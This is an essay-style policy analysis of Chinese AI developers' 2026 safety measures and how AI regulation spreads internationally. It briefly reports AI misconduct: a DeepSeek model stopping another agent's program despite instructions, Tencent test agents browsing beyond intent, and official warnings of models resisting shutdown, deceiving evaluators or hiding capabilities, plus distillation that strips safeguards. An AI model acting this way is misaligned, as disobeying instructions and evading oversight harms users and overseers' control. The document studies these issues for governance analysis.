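An internal ethics committee gives the approval at L2, according to Inc. Russia (2026). If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin at L3, it may delay the weights, publish a different version or restrict particular abilities. It decides separately whether to offer the model through its website and programming interface. As Exame (2026) points out, DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model while keeping its weights private. DeepSeek hasn't named any model it will keep closed.

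Testing without safeguards is the most useful of these conditions, because it shows what someone who downloads the weights could do with them. The red lines are much vaguer. DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). Because the company records the margin of safety internally, buyers and rival governments may never see how it reached a decision.

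Another problem is that a model's level depends on how it compares with other models, so the level can drop without the model becoming any less dangerous. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the frontier is at 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 would fall under L2 and need approval. If a competitor releases an open-weight model that scores 70 the week before DeepSeek's launch, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval.

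DeepSeek could reply that holding back the weaker model would protect hardly anyone once people can download the stronger one. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every open-weight developer adopted this rule, each release at L2 would raise the level below which the others face only light conditions. The least cautious developer would then set the standard for all of them, much as in a race to the bottom.

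The strictest level, L3, also requires little sacrifice from DeepSeek for now. CAISI found V4 Pro about eight months behind American models on general benchmarks, and if it trails by as much in dangerous skills, L3 would not have applied to it. L3 will signal commitment through sacrifice only if DeepSeek reaches the frontier and then keeps its weights private. Inc. Russia notes that customers who need to run a model on their own machines could then turn to Alibaba or Moonshot.

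### Why the companies changed when they did

The measures came close together, and so did several events that might explain them:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | China's industry ministry starts work on a safety benchmark. British and American institutes test Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| September | China publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Z.ai works with Concordia |
| October | SemiAnalysis publishes its count. Fangcun tests a DeepSeek model. Tencent discloses an incident with its agents. Moonshot limits Kimi K3.1 Pro |
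| November | Tencent releases Hy4. The Chinese government warns about loss of control, and officials announce plans for an AI law. Concordia reports on V4 Pro |
| December | DeepSeek publishes its policy |

Firms may be adopting safety measures to compete for foreign trust. A race to the top depends on that motive, and some of the evidence fits it. Tencent chose an evaluator with American and Israeli roots, whose name would mean more to a foreign buyer than to a Chinese one. Moonshot limited its model's hacking skills three months after British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Cheng Yuan of Concordia said that independent evaluators help raise confidence in test results, though he sells such evaluations.

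But the companies' reported statements don't mention winning foreign customers or outdoing American rivals. When Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie spoke about AI that improves itself, he appealed to a shared danger, calling for international cooperation to make it safe "for not just one country, but for all the world". DeepSeek's promise to close its most capable models is also an odd way to attract foreign buyers, who have mostly chosen Chinese models because they are cheap and open.

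The companies may instead have been competing with each other. Five of them acted within about three months, and by then a Chinese developer that had published nothing would have looked careless compared with Tencent. This competition could raise standards in China even without rivalry with the United States.

Chinese developers have borrowed American methods for some time. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* described red-team tests based on an Anthropic framework, according to tech360.tv. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with outside evaluators when he explained to Global Times why such tests matter. Tencent's long system card also follows American practice.

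Imitation explains the form of these documents better than their timing. American companies had published system cards and safety frameworks for years before the autumn of 2026, so Chinese companies must have had another reason to copy them then. The Chinese measures also differ from the American ones where the products differ. Tencent changed what its model learned, and DeepSeek wrote its rules around the release of weights, which matters less to companies that keep their best models closed.

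The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term DeepSeek also used. The EU's code of practice singles out four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's four areas are the same, except that they leave out radiological and nuclear dangers. The code also asks companies to allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk in August 2026, four months before DeepSeek published its policy.

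The wording is still weak evidence that European law caused the policy, since developers can now pick up the vocabulary from other sources. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework drawn mainly from the EU code and put it in the public domain for any developer to copy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another developer's report on its own model, also sorts dangers into "systemic risk categories", with a slightly different list. Researchers use the terms too. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that runs every model through the same tests and groups the results by the code's categories.

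DeepSeek could have taken most of its categories from Chinese research. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had applied the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework that February to cyber offence, manipulation, deception and self-replication. IT之家 reports that DeepSeek's document treats "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as two names for the same thing, which is looser than the legal definition. Europe probably influenced the language, but showing that it influenced the decision would require evidence that DeepSeek was preparing to comply, such as a filing with the Commission.

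Incidents and test results have caused alarm. In October Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised to control its agents' internet access more tightly. The Straits Times reported that in the same month Fangcun saw a DeepSeek model stop another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early components of loss of control in them.

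The companies' statements support this explanation better than any other. Tencent referred to "the potential safety risks posed by advanced cyber and biological capabilities". DeepSeek's policy opens by citing research suggesting that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm. But a company acting for commercial or political reasons would probably say much the same.

The dates only partly fit. Tencent's incident involved agents that got out onto the internet, whereas its restrictions on Hy4 concerned hacking and biology. Training data also has to be filtered before training, so Tencent may well have chosen the filter before October. The dates fit DeepSeek even less well. Concordia found that V4 Pro became substantially safer between April and August, so someone at DeepSeek was already working on the problem before the autumn's publicity and Framework 3.0.

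Chinese firms face pressure from Beijing on AI safety. In September, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published Framework 3.0, which Actualno describes as the first official Chinese warning that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. The framework also lists the risk that models will deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. In November the government went further, warning that advanced models showed signs of escaping human control, which could threaten humanity's survival. Officials then announced plans for laws that would apply to every stage of an AI system's life. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that no single company, industry or country could tackle AI safety alone.

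None of this required the companies to act as they did. According to SemiAnalysis, Framework 3.0 attaches no mandatory duties to a model's capabilities, and China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. But a Chinese company that expects a law has good reason to act early, because it can avoid becoming the example that justifies a harsh rule, and regulators may base a milder rule on what it already does.

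Beijing can also influence companies without publishing a rule. Tech Policy Press argues that because the government could have stopped the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, it must have considered the risk acceptable. Companies would notice if that judgement began to change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Beijing loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. It had reason to feel strong by July 2026, when Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

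Some evidence points the other way. The day after Kimi K3's release, Xi urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, though The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech. A company simply following Xi would not obviously have concluded that it should restrict open weights. The six dimensions of the industry ministry's benchmark also do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, the subjects of the autumn measures. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

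Pressure from Beijing and the companies' own alarm still best explain the timing of the change. The two are hard to separate because officials and engineers were reacting to the same test results. American and European practice mostly explains the form the change took. If that is right, most of the change was what Sheehan calls safety in parallel, and rivalry with the United States played a smaller part. Rivalry may still have made the companies more willing to publish what they did, since Framework 3.0 did not require an 81-page system card and the companies could have acted on their own alarm without publishing one.

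The companies' next releases could show which of these explanations is right. A developer that wants foreign trust would publish its fullest test results for the models it sells abroad, in English and before launch. One mainly worried about Beijing would publish at least as much for models it offers only in China. DeepSeek will face a harder test if one of its models reaches L3, because the policy would then require it to show a margin of safety or give up the openness that made it popular.

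## How national AI safety rules spread to other states

Chinese developers largely copied the structure of their new safety policies from Western documents, and governments borrow from each other in much the same way. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one jurisdiction's adoption of a rule makes others more likely to adopt it. Diffusion could raise safety standards worldwide even if customers never paid extra for safer models. But it counts as a race to the top only if the later governments act because they would otherwise lose business or influence to a rival with stricter rules.

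### Four ways a rule can spread

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of four mechanisms, which also apply to countries:

| Mechanism | Why the second government acts | What it could look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The rule seems to have worked elsewhere | A state copies a reporting rule that exposed accidents early |
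| Competition | Its economy gains or loses from what its neighbours do | A state tightens its rules so that its developers can win back foreign customers |
| Imitation | It wants to resemble a government it looks up to | A small state passes its own version of a famous law |
| Coercion | A stronger government threatens it or pays it | A state drops a rule to avoid tariffs |

Only competition can produce a race, because a government that learns or imitates would act even if it lost nothing from the first government's rule, and a government under coercion is responding to a threat. Competition can also push standards down. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes a theory in which countries compete for investment and exports by making it cheaper to do business.

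The mechanisms are hard to tell apart because all of them can make similar laws appear one after another. Shipan and Volden compared hundreds of cities and found, for example, that the influence of a larger neighbour faded sooner than the other effects, which suggested imitation. AI laws are too few and too recent for such statistics, so the evidence has to come from their wording, their timing and the reasons governments gave. Similar laws may also be unconnected. *Transnational diffusion* notes that scholars agree diffusion requires interdependence, so it is not diffusion when two governments separately reach the same answer to the same danger.

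### The California and Brussels effects

*Trading Up* (1995), by the political scientist David Vogel, describes how competition can spread strict rules. California, which had severe smog, limited car emissions before the federal government did. Congress let it keep stricter limits than the federal ones, and from 1977 let other states adopt California's limits instead. Carmakers couldn't afford to stop selling cars in California. Once they had designed cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to fight the same rule elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress moved the national limits closer to California's.

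Vogel called this the California effect, and he found it in Europe too. German carmakers sold many cars in the United States, so they already knew how to fit catalytic converters. In the 1980s they supported stricter European limits, which were a heavier burden on French and Italian companies that mostly sold small cars closer to home. Companies that could meet strict rules had a reason to want their competitors bound by them too.

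California's influence also depended on federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled the approval for several of the state's vehicle standards, and California sued.

The European Union doesn't need such permission to regulate its own market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and expanded on it in a 2020 book. In the de facto version, companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is easier than running two systems. In the de jure version, other governments copy the rules. Bradford gave five conditions for the de facto effect:

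1. The regulator's market is too large for companies to give up.
2. The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules cover something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers.
5. Making a separate product for other markets costs too much.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the standard example of one jurisdiction's rules spreading to others. Large technology companies changed their privacy policies to comply with it, and it influenced law in at least 120 countries, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023).

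### Testing the conditions on AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied these conditions to the EU's AI Act, then a proposal. They tentatively expected both versions of the effect for parts of the law. They expected the de facto effect to be strongest for certain "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and weaker for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

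| Condition | Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Multinational companies would stay and comply | Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice |
| Capacity to enforce | High | The EU can fine developers, but technical standards are late |
| Strict rules | Stricter than other jurisdictions on some points | True for the most capable models, while duties for high-risk uses are on hold |
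| Demand that can't move | True of some products | True of paid services, but anyone can download open weights from abroad |
| Costly to separate | True of some products and requirements | Still in dispute |

The last condition matters most for safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposing arguments about it. One writer argues that companies had to rebuild their data storage and processing systems to satisfy the GDPR, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents only for Europe. Another replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would be expensive.

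A company will follow a European AI safety rule everywhere if making a separate version for other markets would cost more than complying there. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a separate risk report for Europe costs 1, while giving every government the same report would cost 5 because it reveals useful details to competitors. The company will submit the full report only in Europe. Now suppose that European rules lead it to filter dangerous biology out of its training data. Training a second, unfiltered model would cost 200, while selling the filtered one elsewhere would lose 50 in sales. The company will sell the filtered model everywhere. A rule that changes how companies train a model is therefore more likely to spread than one that adds a confidential document.

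Companies can also release a product later in Europe than elsewhere. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release an image-handling version of its Llama model in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. A developer could release a model in the United States first and finish its European paperwork afterwards. Europeans might benefit from the extra checks, but European rules would not prevent an accident during training or in the months before the European launch.

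### Who signed the European code

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers who follow its safety chapter write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and report incidents by set deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

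The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, along with European developers such as Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. The Commission's list, which it updates as it confirms signatures, includes no well-known Chinese developer.

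Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories to the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act if they sell in Europe, but they have to find their own way to show that they comply.

Some companies signed reluctantly. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Google warned of unintended consequences from the AI Act, and xAI called parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI's main complaints were about matters other than safety, such as copyright. It accepted the rules on catastrophic risk, which it said promoted AI safety.

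The signatures are weaker evidence that Europe changed what companies do. In July 2026, shortly before the EU gained the power to impose fines, OpenAI described how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But OpenAI had published its own safety framework in December 2023, a year and a half before the code existed, and the code's drafters could draw on several such frameworks. Much of the influence therefore ran from companies to the law. The law contributed by making it harder for a company to abandon a practice it had begun voluntarily.

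The Chinese companies' absence is evidence against a race to the top. If European approval had helped American developers win customers' trust, Alibaba or DeepSeek would have had a reason to seek it too.

### What South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil and Japan adopted

Four countries show how selectively governments copy the AI Act:

| Country | Status | What it shares with the AI Act | Where it departs |
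|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for sensitive uses and for models above a computing threshold, and labels on AI-generated content | A threshold ten times higher, no list of banned uses, and very small fines |
| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026 | Risk levels, checks on high-risk systems, and labels | Three levels (high, medium and low), and a state fund to develop AI |
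| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024, but not yet law at the end of July 2026 | Banned uses, risk levels and incident reports | Payment for copyright holders, and reporting deadlines left to regulators |
| Japan | Law in force since 2025 | Very little | No fines, and only a general duty to cooperate with the government |

South Korea combined the EU's approach to regulating AI models with a threshold used in the United States. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Japan but not Vietnam. Only the EU and South Korea used a capability threshold to decide which models to cover. South Korea set its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order and, later, in California law. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would face the EU's extra duties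 but not South Korea's or California's.

South Korea's law is also vaguer than the EU's about what developers should look for. Schwab and colleagues found that it requires them to assess and manage risks but doesn't name any catastrophic danger, such as biological weapons or loss of control. They write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in a later section they count Article 30 of the South Korean law as such a requirement. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would hardly matter to a company like OpenAI, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

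Japan considered the European approach and chose a different one. Its government said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, a bid for investment through light regulation. However, Japan is less permissive than the text of its law suggests. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases also requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major update. The guideline applies only to companies that sell to the state, but it rewards safety directly in that market.

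Brazil and Chile have found it easier to draft a bill based on a foreign AI law than to pass one. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. One of them said that the government's latest draft was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, and that academics, businesses and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that the 20 jurisdictions agree on the form of regulation but differ in its force. Sixteen address at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reports), yet only 22 percent of the provisions are binding. Evaluation bodies have spread to eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The researchers acknowledge that they based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more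 complete than they might by another measure. They also left out defence and national security, where some governments may have stricter rules.

### From California to New York and Illinois

Rules on catastrophic risk have spread faster among American states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest must publish a safety framework and explain how they applied it to each new model. All must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

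New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with lawmakers to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. They dropped the ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and added an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

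California's law therefore weakened New York's bill on its most important point, though New York ended up stricter than California on reporting. New York followed California mostly for uniformity, after developers had told both states that conflicting rules would be costly. Shipan and Volden count this as competition, because a government gains when its rules match its neighbours'. But this gain gives a state no reason to go further than the others, so it leads to a common standard but not to stricter ones.

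States also face coercion from the federal government. Shipan and Volden predicted that cities would pass fewer smoking laws once their state had acted, especially if the state forbade stricter local rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation that would override many of them. A state considering a new law now has to weigh the chance that the federal government will block it.

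When a developer publishes a safety framework under California's SB 53, a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta can read it too. Laws that require publication therefore give foreign buyers evidence at no extra cost, which a confidential report to the EU's AI Office can't do. The developer still decides what its framework promises, but it is liable for penalties of up to $1 million if it breaks those promises.

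### China's rules abroad

Siegmann and Anderljung expected China's AI rules to spread less than the EU's, because companies often already make separate products for China. They thought some Chinese rules might spread through exports, and that governments with similar political aims might copy others.

China requires developers to register public chatbots and, since September 2025, to label AI-generated content. Clear copies of the registration system are hard to find in other countries. Many countries have labelling rules, but these are difficult to trace to China. China ordered labels for some synthetic content in January 2023, before the EU's AI Act became law, but the European Commission had already proposed disclosure of deepfakes in 2021. Vietnam's law requires labels, but its risk levels resemble the EU's, even though Vietnam is a one-party state bordering China and so a likely place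 to find Chinese influence.

The clearest example of a Chinese rule spreading abroad is Beijing's restriction on what chatbots may say about politics, which spread through the models themselves. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated government narratives even when CAISI ran the weights on its own computers. DeepSeek didn't train a separate, uncensored model for foreigners. As in the worked example above, a rule that shaped training spread with the product, though this rule concerned political control of content rather than safety.

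### Which kinds of rule have travelled

| Kind of rule | Where it is binding | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The EU and many other countries | Very widely, through the GDPR |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China, the EU, India, South Korea and Vietnam, among others | Widely, within a few years |
| Discrimination and other harms from particular uses | South Korea and Vietnam, and later the EU | To several laws, and to bills in Brazil and Chile |
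| Catastrophic risk from the most capable models | The EU and California, with New York to follow | Mainly within the United States |

Labelling rules spread easily because labels are cheap and voters have seen deepfakes. The EU's version began to apply in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026), companies that sign the labelling code must use at least two kinds of machine-readable marking where necessary, because no single technique is reliable enough. But labelling does not prevent a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

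Few governments have dealt with that danger. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system is capable of. Only one covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking. Prohibitions were most common where they could be added to an older body of law, such as criminal law or online safety law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied has a binding rule in force that requires model developers to report serious incidents.

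This gap may matter less than it seems, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and the EU and California together can regulate nearly all the American ones. A Peruvian law on frontier models would add little. The more serious gap is in China, where Framework 3.0 is voluntary. Foreign laws apply to a Chinese developer only if it sells in the markets they cover, but the published weights of its models are available everywhere.

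### Delay in Europe and pressure from Washington

The EU has postponed part of its AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July, moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported.

Supporters of the delay pointed out that the original date would have required companies to comply before the necessary technical standards were ready. They also argued that the delay would help Europe compete, citing a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. Critics replied that the delay leaves people without protection for longer and penalises companies that had prepared on time.

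The competitive argument is an example of rivalry lowering a standard, but the delay didn't apply to the duties on the most capable models, which began in August 2025. The same amendments also banned AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented. The delay mostly affects rules on discrimination and product safety. Europe has so far kept its rules on catastrophic risk, though they are still incomplete. Schwab and colleagues note that the amendments removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice apply to everyone, so the most detailed rules bind only the companies that signed.

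American pressure, a form of coercion, has mostly pushed other states toward weaker rules. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and rules discriminated against American technology companies. That November, South Korea promised in a trade agreement that its digital rules wouldn't discriminate against American companies. None of this pressure specifically targeted tests for dangerous capabilities, but a government that fears tariffs over its digital rules has a reason to avoid writing new ones.

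Bradford's conditions leave out this kind of retaliation. They describe a company weighing access to the European market against the cost of compliance, without intervention from its home government. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks the EU could regulate foreign technology in the past partly because few politicians elsewhere paid attention. He thinks this has changed, and that countries without frontier developers would do better to govern how people use AI than to try to constrain how others build it.

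### Aviation safety ratings

Governments could also deliberately use market access to reward safety, as they do in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and publishes the results, but it can't punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can keep that country's airlines out of the United States if it doesn't. Trager and colleagues note that China and the EU have related policies. China, for example, recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

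Losing a good FAA safety rating is expensive for a country's airlines. In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India, partly because it had too few trained inspectors, and Indian airlines could no longer add flights to the United States. India recruited more inspectors, and the FAA restored its rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its rating in 2021 and recovered it in 2023 after changing how it supervised airlines. In both cases, a foreign government restricted access because of safety, and the country then improved its conduct. The evidence from AI customers did not meet this full standard.

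Several features of aviation make this possible. The United States protects its own citizens by enforcing the standard, since Americans fly on foreign planes. Inspectors can count trained staff and read maintenance records. An airline also has to land in New York to serve passengers there, while an AI model can serve users in the city from a server anywhere in the world.

The ratings raise the weakest countries to a minimum standard but don't make the best ones compete, because a country that already has the top rating gains no extra flights by becoming safer. To start a race, an AI rating would need several grades, like Euro NCAP's stars, with better access or larger public contracts for each higher grade.

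### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt international minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. In one version, the country would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

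Member states would then refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. In the stronger form of the proposal, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments usually hesitate to punish a violator because each would rather let the others bear the cost. If the restrictions are already law, punishment happens automatically and governments have to organise to prevent it. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties tied to trade are much more likely than others to achieve their aims.

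Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban because they can't tell whether a foreign company used an uncertified model to design a toy or write a contract. The proposal concedes that software is harder to control than physical goods. Open weights make enforcement even harder, because a company in a certified country could download an uncertified model without leaving a trace at the border. The export ban on chips is more practical, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China for strategic reasons. The ban would give China a reason to seek certification only if its government believed that a safety certificate could lift those restrictions, and the United States hasn't offered that.

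Testing is another weak point. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Certifying countries rather than AI systems partly avoids this problem, because an auditor can check whether a regulator has enough engineers and the legal power to halt a training run. But a well-staffed regulator with unreliable tests could still approve a dangerous model. The computing threshold would also need frequent revision, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing power. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a factor of 10,000.

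Enforcement would be hardest against a powerful country that failed the audit. The FAA could restrict Mexican airlines with little harm to Americans. If the United States lost its certificate, Europe would have to ban products that relied on American AI, which would immediately hurt European companies and invite retaliation. Trager and colleagues recognise that the stronger version of the agreement could collapse if a few key markets left. The proposal also leaves out military AI, where the incentive to race is strongest.

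Excluded countries would have their own objections. Poorer states may lack the money and staff to run a licensing system, and would then lose access to markets and chips even if they had not been reckless. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could monitor companies for these states, share safe technology with them and give them seats on its board. They also suggest that a small group of countries could start alone and admit others later. That would make agreement easier, but if the founders were all American allies, China could reasonably see the standards as a trade barrier.

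Inspections also raise fears of spying. States with less advanced industries may have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets, and rivals could use AI inspections the same way. The proposal therefore leaves the inspection of companies mainly to each country's own regulator. This has the same weakness as using national auditors, since the other side has to trust the regulator.

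A certificate can motivate a rival only if the rival can earn it. The FAA's ratings meet this condition. When India lost its access, it knew what it had to fix and regained access within 15 months. No government has yet told any foreign AI developers or their regulators which safety results would give the developers access to its market.

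## How rivals respond when safety becomes a point of competition

A government that can't win access to a foreign market by making its AI safer can instead discredit its rival's systems, shut them out, or let its own developers skip precautions to gain speed. Chinese developers matched some Western practices in autumn 2026, though probably more because of their government and their own alarm than to outdo American companies.

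In the worked example, Careful was the better choice when (q − 0.5)M was greater than 0.3W − 10. Discrediting a rival lowers q, because buyers find it harder to tell who is careful. Shutting a rival out lowers M, because fewer customers are free to choose. For a government that expects AI to decide who leads the world, W is very high, so speed is more attractive than any market.

| Response | When a state is likely to choose it |
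|---|---|
| Match the rival's standard | It can still sell to the buyers who care, and their business is worth more than the delay |
| Discredit the rival | Buyers can't check the accusation themselves |
| Shut the rival out | It fears spying or wants to protect its own companies, and can manage without the rival's models |
| Cut its own safety | The prize looks enormous, the rival is close, and neither side can verify a promise to slow down |

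### American accusations against Chinese models

A State Department spokesperson said that American companies' use of Chinese models "raises serious concerns" and that the models were "designed to advance Beijing's narratives", according to Engadget. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the department also told American embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. CAISI's tests support the charge about narratives, but a Chinese developer could not answer it by making its model less willing to help with weapons, because the charge concerns political control of content.

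The most detailed American accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. American developers' terms of use forbid it, so a company that does it has to disguise its requests.

ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* recounts that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the traffic would have been hard to spot one account at a time. The White House took up the accusation in an April memo, but Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would deter anyone.

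On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop reported that the advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports its allegations that DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The advisory also said that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data from distillation.

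This is more evidence than most official warnings contain, but a foreign buyer can't easily check it. The requests went to American companies' servers, so the accused companies' competitors hold the records. The advisory also claims that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is even harder to test.

By the definitions used here, distillation is mainly a security problem, because it resembles theft, but it could also affect safety. A developer can keep the answers that teach a skill and discard the refusals, producing a model that has the skill without the safeguards. The White House made a weaker version of this argument. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation could remove guardrails that keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".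 Those guardrails have little to do with preventing catastrophe. A direct test of a Chinese model's safeguards, such as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, is better evidence of how safe the model is than a count of copied answers.

Beijing denied the US accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the coverage describes no change in how any of them trains its models. Several of the six adopted safety measures that autumn, but those dealt with hacking, biology and the release of weights, not distillation.

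### China's claim about Claude Code

China has made a similar accusation against Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Engadget reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said the tool contained a backdoor, a hidden way into users' systems, that posed a "serious threat". According to MacCarthy, the authorities also told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that let the United States watch what users do.

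Neither account gives technical evidence for the claim. Without it, an outsider can't tell a deliberate backdoor from an ordinary software flaw, or from a program that reports routine usage data to its maker. The accusation concerns security rather than misuse, since a tool that spied on its users could still refuse every dangerous request.

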